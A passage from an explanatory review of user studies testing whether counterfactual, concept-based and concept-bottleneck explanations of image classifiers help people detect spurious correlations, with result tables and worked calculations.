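Each participant saw one display, a grid with ten rows of five pictures. The simplest display was a baseline without any explanation method. It showed random pictures, sorted by the classifier's output into columns from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies.

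The second display used counterfactuals, pictures that a program alters until the classifier's output changes. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers z and can also turn z back into the picture. Its output is

f = w · z + b

Adding α times w to z changes the output by α (w · w). For example, if w = (2, 1), b = 0 and z = (1, 1), the output is 3. With α = −1, z becomes (−1, 0) and the output becomes −2, a change of −5. Running the network backwards from the new z gives an image that would produce that output. Each row showed one animal changing in this way.

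The researchers built the concept display using matrix factorisation on the activations of a middle layer. They allowed negative numbers because this network's activations can be negative. They kept the five of the ten resulting concepts that correlated most with the output. Each concept had two rows of example pictures, one for each direction of its effect, with the matching regions highlighted. They did not label the rows "Peeky" and "Stretchy", because the correlations were so weak that the labels would have been wrong for some of the animals pictured.

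### What participants concluded

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people online, 80 for each display. Participants watched three instruction videos, had to pass comprehension tests and earned a bonus of 40 pence for each correct answer. They rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and wrote a sentence to justify each rating.

The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to do better with counterfactuals than with sorted pictures, and worse with concepts. Two annotators then read the justifications and excluded 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task, leaving 192. They excluded 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the baseline.

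The table gives the share of correct ratings.

| Attribute and correct rating | Sorted pictures (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position, relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour, relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape, relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background, irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture, irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
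| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on average, calling everything relevant would score 60%, and calling everything irrelevant would score 40%. The concept group did worse than all three.

From this group's scores, we can calculate the share of people who called each attribute relevant: 81% for the background, 68% for posture, 46% for the legs, and 32% each for colour and shape. More people called the two irrelevant attributes, background and posture, relevant than any of the three that were. Random answers would have put every share near 50%, so people did draw conclusions from the concepts, but those conclusions were mostly wrong.

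Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures overall. They helped people to recognise the legs and the colour, but they also led more people to suspect the background, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons by attribute. The counterfactuals do change the background slightly, about a tenth as much as they change the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

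Colour is the most informative attribute here because it is a shortcut that would help the classifier. Only 59% of people in this study found the colour bias from sorted pictures, as did only 49% of the 43 people in a preliminary study. In an earlier test by Schuessler and colleagues, 43% of 30 people found a colour bias this way. ESCAPE users also missed nearly all the colour biases in photographs of cats and dogs.

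In their written answers, many participants expected every picture to fit the pattern, so they ruled colour out when they saw a few blue Stretchies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias, which suggests that this expectation was one reason for missing it. Others accepted that a classifier can predict "Peeky" more often for blue animals without doing so every time, which helped them deal with such exceptions.

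### Why the concept display misled people

A highlighted region shows where a concept is but not what it is. Colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting an animal could indicate any of them. Leg position is even harder to identify because it is a relation between the legs and the spine. Sixt and colleagues counted 38 participants who expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One of them rejected leg position because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal.

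This explains why people missed the relevant attributes but not why 81% chose the background, and the researchers do not discuss that result for this group. The coarse highlighting may be responsible, because it came from a layer that divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid, so a cell at the animal's edge also contains background. Twenty people in the concept group justified ratings by how often they had seen evidence for a feature. Anyone who counted rows with some background highlighted could easily have reached the wrong answer.

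The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's output, at 0.21 to 0.34, so each accounted for between 4% and 12% of the variation in the output (the square of its correlation). Even a participant who understood every row would have learned little about how the classifier decides. The other two groups could also see how the output changed from left to right, while the concept group had to infer relevance from rows without class labels.

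The experiment cannot separate the effects of the extraction and the display. A fourth group that saw well-chosen concepts in the same format, such as a row of red animals and a row of blue ones, would have shown which contributed more to the poor result. The result is therefore strong evidence against this combination of extraction and display, but weaker evidence that people cannot recognise biases in concepts.

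Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to be difficult for explanations that highlight regions. They argue that a method that fails here would probably also fail on photographs with overlapping features. That argument reasonably applies to hair colour and hair length in CelebA, but less to backgrounds.

### Biases that nobody has mentioned

The participants who rated Peeky and Stretchy at least knew which five attributes to consider. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined the harder case where a user does not know what the bias might be. Its example is an engineer who receives a knee x-ray classifier and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

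They planted three signals in pictures of one class: a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their datasets were hand x-rays sorted by bone age, knee x-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To check that a model relied on a signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the signal's class

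If adding the tag to 200 such x-rays makes the model predict "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

For the hand x-rays, they tested concept activation with TCAV, which measures whether a step along a concept vector raises the output for a class. The ordinary concepts were six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists examine to judge bone age. A radiologist marked these regions in 325 images per concept, and the researchers refitted each vector 100 times. They then used a statistical test to compare the concept scores of spurious and normal models.

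When the user knew about the tag or the stripes and supplied a concept for them, the scores revealed that the model relied on them. When the user tested only the six anatomical concepts, the test found no significant difference between the two kinds of model. A normal-looking score for "wrist" therefore gives a user no reason to look for a tag, although the result doesn't show that there is no difference.

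TCAV failed to detect the model's reliance on the blurred background even when the user tested for blur, although adding blur changed the model's answer in more than 85% of eligible pictures. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, which often highlighted a tag even in models that did not use it.

Adebayo and colleagues partly tested whether a program that extracts concepts without being given a list can find an unknown bias. They used ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

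### How people rated the biased models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

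| What people saw | Normal model, uninformed | Biased model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Biased model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods led uninformed people to clearly reject a biased model, and that only TCAV led informed people to do so. This is correct if a rating of 2 counts as rejection and a rating of 3 does not.

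The results look slightly more favourable when compared between columns. With TCAV, both uninformed and informed people rated the biased model one point lower than the normal one. The warning lowered the ratings of both models without widening the gap, so it may have made people more suspicious of models in general rather than better at telling them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

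The wording of the question also makes the ratings hard to interpret. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 can therefore come from someone who missed the bias or from someone who noticed it and did not mind. Sixt and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking whether an attribute was relevant.

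### Whether the information is there at all

An explanation could contain evidence of a bias that people fail to see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this possibility by replacing the user with a second classifier. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train 100 image classifiers that rely on an artefact, such as a small square in the corner, and 100 that do not.
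2. Generate explanations of their predictions.
3. Train the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, so that it learns to tell which kind an explanation comes from.
4. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is the accuracy in step 4, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers first derived a measure based on information. If the second classifier learns as well as possible, its average loss in bits is

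loss = 1 − D

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations from biased and unbiased models. It is 0 if the two sets are the same and 1 if they never overlap. The second classifier rarely learned well enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers report its accuracy instead.

The three artefacts were a square, a stripe and random noise, used on generated pictures of flat and solid shapes. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the artefacts.

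| Explanation | Flat shapes | Solid shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72% to 83% | 99% to 100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80% to 89% | 68% to 87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71% to 74% | 57% to 72% |

Extracted concepts did worst in most of these tests but still better than chance. In the researchers' idealised example, even a perfect concept explanation would have allowed only 75% accuracy. For every picture with the artefact, the explanation shows whether the model is biased, but for pictures without it, biased and unbiased models produce the same concepts, so the second classifier can do no better than chance.

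Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures Adebayo and colleagues used to compare heatmaps. One measure gave a perfect heatmap a score of 1.000 and a purely random one 0.965, so a high score does not show that a heatmap is useful. This objection applies less to the TCAV results, which are based on a significance test, and not at all to the ratings by 200 people.

The two papers have opposing titles but measured different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations look different to someone without prior knowledge and whether people reject biased models. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether a program can learn the difference from labelled examples. They trained the program on explanations from 70 models with the same artefact it later had to detect, so the bias counted as unknown only in a limited sense. A practitioner with a single classifier has no such training set.

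Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, but they say that much of the information is invisible to human observers. For the solid shapes, their program was almost always right about heatmaps of pictures that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to its class, although the researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that revealed the bias. At this step, a program with enough examples can therefore use evidence that a person cannot.

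### Choosing the less biased of two models

*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) reports a smaller experiment with a more encouraging result for people. The method extracts concepts by grouping feature maps, the parts of a network that each respond to some pattern. Two feature maps are grouped together if, in most pictures, they respond most strongly to the same place, such as an animal's muzzle.

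To display a concept, the program covers part of a picture and checks how far the picture moves in a ranking of all pictures of its class:

importance = |old position − new position|

If covering a cat's eyes moves the picture from 20th to 140th place, the eyes have an importance of 120. The program first tests quarters of the picture, then repeats the test on smaller and smaller pieces of the important quarters. It then brightens the areas that mattered most.

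The researchers compared a normal classifier of cats and dogs with a biased one, trained on only 50 dark cats and 50 beige dogs. They showed 24 people eight pairs of displays, one from each model, and asked which model seemed to highlight only the parts that matter for telling cats from dogs. They did not explain to the participants what bias in a network is.

Participants correctly chose the normal model in 149 of 192 answers, or 78%. The 13 without a computing background were right 73% of the time, and the 11 with one were right 83% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between pairs. All 24 participants were right about one pair, but only 14 were right about another. Fewer than half of the participants without a computing background were right about the latter.

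Comparing two classifiers was a much easier task than rating the attributes of one. Suppose that each display gives a viewer an impression of how suspicious the model is, and that these impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for normal models and 0.87 for biased ones. A viewer who compares one of each and picks the less suspicious will be right 73% of the time. If the same viewer sees one model at a time and calls it biased above some cut-off, they will be right at most 67% of the time, with the cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 0.43. Someone who has never seen a normal model cannot know where to put the cut-off. A cautious viewer who objects only above 1.5 would miss 74% of the biased models.

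In practice, people usually have only one classifier, with no unbiased version to compare it with. Participants in the comparison also did not have to say what the bias was. They could prefer the display that highlighted eyes and muzzles without suspecting that the other model relied on fur colour. A display that only highlights regions cannot show that colour was the reason.

People may also have recognised a badly trained model rather than a bias, because the biased classifier was trained on 100 pictures and the normal one on almost 20,000. A better control would be a third model trained on 100 pictures with a natural mix of colours. If people rejected that model as often as the biased one, their answers would have little to do with the planted bias. The result of Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues therefore does not contradict the poor performance with concepts in the study of Peeky and Stretchy.

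### How many concepts a person can use

People also have to check whether each concept is present in a picture, and they do this less well when the list of concepts is long. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 online participants and a classifier that labels scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

Participants who saw concepts marked each one as present or absent in a picture. The interface added up the weights of the concepts marked present and displayed the total for each of four classes. Participants then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

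| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Median time per picture | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the class with the highest total matched the classifier's answer. The researchers had selected pictures for which correct marking would always give the right class, so the mismatches come from concepts that people overlooked or wrongly marked as present. Participants did only slightly better with concepts than with example pictures, and they took longer.

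In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. Bars showed how often each explanation matched the classifier. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32.

That number is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the experiment found no point at which people suddenly fail. Recognition fell by 10.7 percentage points from 8 to 16 concepts and by 4.2 points from 16 to 32, and the researchers did not test recognition with longer lists. The preferences came from people who knew little about machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a developer debugging a model might accept a longer list if it were more accurate.

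A short list of concepts may leave out the spurious one that someone looking for a bias needs to see. A person could work through a long list in several short sessions, but each judgement would still take time. Participants in this study were not asked to judge which concepts were spurious.

### Explanations that change with the pictures

A viewer may also notice a suspicious concept that reflects the example pictures more than the classifier. Concept-based explanations usually need a probe dataset, a collection of pictures with concept labels that are run through the trained classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and got very different results.

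With ADE20K, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was among the main concepts for "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20K. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and only 0.5% of ADE20K pictures. Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on dogs to recognise cornfields, but nothing in the ADE20K explanation would suggest this.

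Concept vectors also depended on the collection. The researchers fitted vectors for 32 concepts with each collection and measured the cosine of the angle between the two versions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, although each vector separated the pictures in its own collection well. For "rock", the cosine was −0.024, so two users who tested a classifier's sensitivity to "rock" with different collections would be testing almost unrelated directions.

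The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, which makes the explanation more relevant to what the classifier learned. But as with the cats and keyboards, an investigator also needs some pictures in which the suspected link is absent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, the class "bathroom" was easier to learn than the concepts "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably does not identify a bathroom by first detecting a toilet. A person who accepts "toilet" as valid evidence may therefore be approving a reason the classifier does not use, without learning what it relies on.

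### Whether newer displays are better

Newer displays make individual concepts much easier to understand. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a version of MCD that uses the Segment Anything Model to cut pictures into objects and parts. This model learned from outlines that people had drawn, so its segments tend to follow the edges of things that people recognise. The original MCD highlights blocks of a grid, much like the concept display for Peeky and Stretchy.

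The researchers showed 41 people a picture with one highlighted region and five groups of example regions, with each group representing a concept. Participants had to choose the group that the highlighted region belonged to, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They also said which concepts they recognised and described them in a word or two.

| Method | Region matched to the right concept | Concepts people could recognise | Recognisable and described differently from the others |
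|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

The gap between the last two columns is widest for MCD because people often gave several of its concepts the same description. A viewer who sees "fur" in three concepts cannot easily tell them apart, so HU-MCD's more distinct concepts are an improvement.

However, the matching test does not measure whether people recognise a bias. Sixt and colleagues had already objected to tasks of this kind because a person can sort pictures into concepts without learning anything about the classifier. As an example of how their method could help, Grobrügge and colleagues report that it extracted human hands as a concept for the class "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold these frogs in photographs. The researchers noticed this themselves and did not test whether participants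 would see it as a problem.

Better outlines would keep the background out of the highlighted area around Peeky, but even a perfect outline of a red animal does not show whether its colour, shape or posture matters.

Other recent user studies also focus on whether explanations make sense to people. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people matched pictures to concepts, picked out pictures that did not belong and named what the others had in common. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures of what a classifier responds to. For "dog sled", these pictures prominently show spurious features. The 100 participants in its user study judged whether such pictures matched the areas the classifier attends to, not whether it should attend to them. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026),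 a language model, rather than people, rated how interpretable the concepts were.

Some displays now include more context. Enouen and Galhotra show ten small patches for each visual concept and let the viewer open three whole pictures in which the concept is active. A patch of green could be grass, a leaf or a painted wall, and the whole picture can show which it is and whether it belongs to the object.

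## Whether people can pick out the spurious concepts from a list

In most of the recognition studies, people had to work out from pictures what a concept was before judging it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead gave people a short list of concept names and asked them to remove the ones likely to cause trouble, which they did quickly and well. Other researchers later failed to reproduce the result, but this probably has more to do with how removing concepts affects a classifier than with people's judgement.

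### Choosing from ten names

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built nine scenarios from MetaShift, including the keyboards with cats, and trained a post-hoc concept bottleneck model for each one to sort pictures into five classes. In one class, called the shifted class, every training picture also showed something unrelated that was absent from the test pictures. Each class had 50 training and 50 test pictures.

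A program proposed concepts by looking up the class names in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. It took terms for what each thing is, has, is part of and is made of, and for its properties. CLIP turned each term into a concept vector. After training, the program ranked the concepts by their weight for the shifted class and displayed the top ten.

The participants were 30 volunteers who worked or did research in machine learning. They saw the names of the five classes, which class was shifted, and the ten concepts. The instructions asked them to remove concepts that "might hinder generalization" and suggested dropping any that seemed completely unrelated to the class. Nobody told them what the spurious concept was, and they learned how their edits affected accuracy only after finishing all nine scenarios. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per scenario.

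The researchers compared these edits with random pruning, which removes the same number of the ten concepts as the participant did, chosen at random. They also used two oracles that have access to data from the test conditions. Greedy pruning removes the same number of concepts one at a time, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights.

The table shows accuracy on test pictures of the shifted class, with the spurious concept in brackets.

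| Shifted class | Unedited | Random | People | Greedy | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard (cat) | 52.0% | 41.2% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Car (snow) | 62.0% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |
| Bed (cat) | 70.0% | 67.7% | 81.3% | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| Bed (dog) | 72.0% | 64.7% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Couch (cat) | 68.0% | 70.1% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Pillow (clock) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
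| Fork (tomato) | 60.0% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 68.5% | 96.0% |
| Television (fireplace) | 42.0% | 42.8% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| Painting (lamp) | 58.0% | 57.9% | 60.7% | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Average | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |

People's edits raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average, or about five more correct pictures out of 50. Random pruning lowered it by 1.6 points, so the improvement did not come simply from removing heavily weighted concepts. Each of the 30 participants raised the nine models' average accuracy, 26 improved at least six models, and eight improved all nine.

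The gains averaged 14 points in the four scenarios with cats or dogs and less than 7 in the other five. The keyboard scenario accounted for 30% of the total gain, though the average over the other eight was still 7.9 points. The evidence that different people can pick out spurious concepts is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can do so for different kinds of bias.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the comparison with their hybrid model, whose second predictor works directly from the activations and so could still use the cat after its concept was pruned. People still raised its accuracy by 9.4 points, compared with 12.4 for greedy pruning and 22.4 for fine-tuning.

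### How close people came to the oracles

In the ordinary model, people achieved a gain of 9.9 points, about 83% of greedy pruning's 12.0 and 49% of fine-tuning's 20.4. They were 2.1 points behind greedy pruning but much further behind fine-tuning, at 10.5 points. The two methods are easy to confuse because Yuksekgonul and colleagues label both as oracles.

Both are oracles, so neither could be used in place of a person. To remove four concepts out of ten, greedy pruning tries 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 removals and checks each against data from the test conditions. The participants had only the concepts' names and what they knew about keyboards.

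People nevertheless did better than greedy pruning in three scenarios: cars with snow, beds with cats and pillows with clocks. This is possible because greedy pruning considers one removal at a time. Suppose "snow" and "ice" are both on the list for cars. Removing either one may change little because the other still influences the classifier, so greedy pruning removes other concepts instead. A person can see that the two are related and remove both.

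The result was the opposite for the couches with cats, where people reached 75.1% and greedy pruning reached 88.2% with the same number of removals. Some harmful concepts must have had reasonable-looking names, or some helpful ones odd-looking names.

Fine-tuning can raise the weights of useful concepts as well as undo a bias, so the gap between people and fine-tuning doesn't measure how much bias people missed. For televisions, fine-tuning gained 46 points and greedy pruning gained only 6, which suggests that removing concepts from that list could not repair much of the damage. One possible reason is that "fireplace" was not on the list for people to reject, since ConceptNet describes what a television has and is made of.

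Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on the shifted class in two scenarios, and often on the other classes. Averaged across scenarios, accuracy over all five classes was 82.2% after people's pruning, about the same as after greedy pruning (82.3%) and higher than after fine-tuning (79.9%), after random pruning (79.9%) or without editing (80.3%). The differences are small because four of the five classes had no planted bias to fix.

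### What the list did for the participants

The participants had to do only one of the five steps in the search for a bias, which was to judge which concepts were spurious. The concepts came from a database and were already ranked by the model's weights. The weights also showed roughly what the classifier relied on, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that they may not reflect a concept's causal effect. The list also had only ten names, well below the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

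Participants could make most of these judgements using common sense, such as knowing that a keyboard can appear without a cat. The instructions had also told them that some concepts might do harm. In the ESCAPE study, by contrast, participants had to think of concepts such as "cage" or "grass" themselves, and they found 40% of the planted biases.

Real lists are not always so easy to judge. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained similar models on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes in which earlier researchers had identified objects that often appear with certain companions. These are some of the top concepts they found:

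| Object | Known companion | Five highest-weighted concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Skateboard | Person | paved surface, person, outsole, instep, footwear |
| Cup | Dining table | table, coaster brake, crockery, dining table, column |
| Apple | Fruit | apple tree, fruit, edible fruit, citrus fruit, produce |
| Hair drier | Towel | shower, bathroom, toiletry, plumbing fixture, toilet |

"Person" is easy to reject for a skateboard. For the cup, the known companion is the table, although "coaster brake", a part of a bicycle, is the strangest entry. This dataset counts "fruit" as a companion of apples, but a sensible person might keep it because an apple is a fruit. All five concepts for the hair drier describe a bathroom. Removing them all would be correct, but it would leave the model with little evidence for hair driers.

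The study also cannot show how often people reject valid concepts. Every model had a planted bias, so even participants who removed anything that looked odd were never editing a classifier without one. People removed 3.65 concepts on average, although each scenario had only one planted companion. Some of the extra removals may have been sensible, such as "whiskers" along with "cat", and others may have been mistakes that did little harm. The researchers scored the edits by accuracy, so there is no precision or recall to compare with the ESCAPE figures.

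A readable concept name can also be misleading. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that even the most important concepts in post-hoc bottleneck models are often absent from the image being classified. A participant who rejects "cat" as spurious is judging the word, but the model uses a vector that may also respond to dogs, fur or cushions.

People did much better than chance, but the experiment did not compare them with any program given the same task and information, such as one that could read the ten names and apply some general knowledge.

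### The attempt to reproduce the result

In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested three claims from the original paper. They largely confirmed that a post-hoc bottleneck keeps most of the original network's accuracy and does not need a labelled concept dataset. They could not reproduce the claim that people can improve a model by editing its concepts.

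Two experiments failed. In the first, the researchers already knew the spurious concept and pruned it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had done this in ten settings, for example by training a model on tables with dogs, removing "dog" from the evidence for "table" and testing on tables with cats. Their accuracy on the shifted class rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when they also rescaled the remaining weights. For Midavaine and colleagues, accuracy barely changed, going from 86.37% to 86.39% with pruning alone and to 86.38% with rescaling.

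The second experiment was the user study.

| Edit | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 82.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| People's pruning | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 74.7% |

The reproduction almost certainly used new participants. According to the guide to its code, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* on GitHub, the researchers cannot publish the user-study data because of the GDPR, the European privacy law. The participants' average time, 36.6 seconds, also differed slightly from the original study's.

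The people in the reproduction did a little worse than random pruning, but this is weak evidence against the original finding, because pruning did harm almost regardless of which concepts were removed. The best and worst ways of choosing were only 1.4 points apart, compared with 13.6 in the original. Even greedy pruning, which chooses removals by their effect on accuracy, lost 7.5 points, because it has to remove as many concepts as the participant did, even when every removal does harm.

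The two studies may also have measured accuracy over different classes. Midavaine and colleagues' starting accuracy of 82.2% is far above the original 62.0% for the shifted class but close to the original 80.3% for all five classes. If they reported accuracy over all classes, any change in the shifted class would look about five times smaller. The original gain of 9.3 points from pruning and rescaling would shrink to just under 2 points, which is still far more than the 0.02 points they found, so the choice of measure cannot explain the failure by itself.

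If the other four classes were unaffected, an overall loss of 8.9 points in the user study would mean that the shifted class lost about 45 points. Removing three or four concepts would then have left the models barely able to recognise that class.

The code may also have differed. Midavaine and colleagues report that some details and code were missing, and they had to write some of the implementation themselves. According to their guide, their test with known concepts covered six settings and used a single random seed, so it was smaller than the original. Yuksekgonul and colleagues now recommend the reproduction on their code page as "very detailed". A second team could not repeat the user study's positive result, and the reason is still unclear.

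### When removing the right concept lowers accuracy

In the original test with known concepts, pruning the spurious concept lowered accuracy on the shifted class in three of the ten settings. For keyboards, accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, then rose to 72% after the researchers rescaled the remaining weights. With rescaling, accuracy in all ten settings was at least as high as before pruning.

Bénard and colleagues found a much more extreme case when they trained models on beds with cats and tested them on beds with dogs. Pruning "cat" from a linear bottleneck model reduced its accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. In their own non-linear model, the same edit reduced accuracy only from 87% to 82%.

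Instead of a single weight, the non-linear model, called a Hoeffding concept bottleneck model, uses a separate curve for each concept and adds up the results:

total for a class = constant + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the concept scores, and f₁ and f₂ are the curves. A program finds the curves by fitting an ensemble of decision trees to the scores, then splitting the ensemble's output into one part for each concept. Most curves are nearly flat at first, rise or fall sharply when the score passes a threshold, and then level off. A person can read each curve and prune a concept by setting its contribution to zero.

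A linear model can give the wrong answer after a person correctly prunes a spurious concept. Suppose its total for "bed" is 3 × cat + 1 × pillow. A picture of a dog on a bed scores 0.9 for "pillow" and 0.6 for "cat", because dogs look somewhat like cats. The total for "bed" is 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, which is higher than the total of 1.5 for "cow". Pruning "cat" leaves 0.9, so the answer becomes "cow". The person was right that a bed doesn't need a cat, but pruning lowered the total for "bed" while the weights for other classes stayed the same. Rescaling would raise the weight of "pillow" from 1 to 4 and the total to 3.6, so the answer would be "bed" again.

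In the non-linear model, a clearly visible pillow might contribute 2.0 and the cat only 0.7. Pruning "cat" would then leave 2.0, still enough to beat "cow".

Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. This is hard to reconcile with the model recognising 78% of beds that had dogs on them instead of cats before the edit. More likely, its "cat" score also responds to dogs. If so, the concept was still useful in this test, because every bed had a pet and most pictures of cars or airplanes presumably did not. A test on empty beds would have been a fairer check of the decision to remove the concept. The user study used test pictures without the spurious companion, which may be one reason pruning helped more there.

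The comparison also favours the non-linear model, because Bénard and colleagues set the weights to zero without rescaling the others. It shows that plain pruning can destroy a linear classifier, but it doesn't rule out repairing one by other means.

Across six shifts of this kind, removing the concept that the experimenters knew to be spurious lowered average accuracy over all five classes from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the non-linear one. Of the twelve edits, nine lowered accuracy, two left it unchanged and one raised it by 0.4 points. Anyone who judged the edits by these figures would conclude that most of them removed the wrong concept. People's correct choices can also lower accuracy, so a drop after people prune a model is weak evidence that they picked the wrong concepts.

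The same team also tried removing clearly irrelevant concepts. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, their linear model recognised frogs partly by "horse's foot", "feline" and "ratline", a rope on a sailing ship. Removing 13 such concepts from the linear model lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, while removing five from the non-linear model lowered its accuracy only from 96.2% to 95.1%. The linear model had been using the scores for these concepts to carry other information about the pictures, which was lost when the concepts were removed.

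Under certain conditions, a concept is mathematically guaranteed to contribute nothing to the non-linear model if the other concepts already contain everything it reveals about the class. This helps with redundant concepts but not necessarily spurious ones, because a cat that appears with every bed may well add information in the training data. On Waterbirds, the non-linear model still relied on "harbor", "lake" and "sea".

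Bénard and colleagues sorted the Waterbirds concepts by hand and removed the ones they considered background. Most of these choices are easy to accept, but they also counted "matted" and "porous" as background, and the words alone do not show whether that is right. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds fell from 34.9% to 11.7% over land and from 89.3% to 36.1% over water. Without the background concepts, the model answered "landbird" far too often. Overall accuracy fell from 70.4% to 61.4%, whereas retraining the model on the bird concepts alone raised it to 72.7%.

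## Language models in place of human judges, and retraining after removal

Removing the right concepts can still make a classifier perform worse, because the remaining weights no longer work well together. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrain the classifier after the removal, using the removed concepts to guide training. They had both people and a language model choose which concepts to remove, so theirs is one of the few experiments that allow a comparison between the two.

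### What the two kinds of judge had to do

The human judges were six computer science graduate students. They judged two types of model on each of two datasets, Waterbirds and the cats-and-dogs version of MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra trained each model three times, and two students judged each trained version.

One type, the post-hoc concept bottleneck, used roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words. These came from a list that mixed things and textures ("bamboo", "bookcase", "polka dots") with features of the animals ("hooked seabird beak", "floppy ears"). The other type, PIP-Net, used about 100 to 200 visual concepts, which are small image patches it learns that recur in the training pictures.

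The students' instructions explained the problem using the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. For patches, students marked concepts that did not focus on the right object. For words, they marked concepts that seemed irrelevant or non-causal, and the instructions said that the list contained some potentially spurious candidates.

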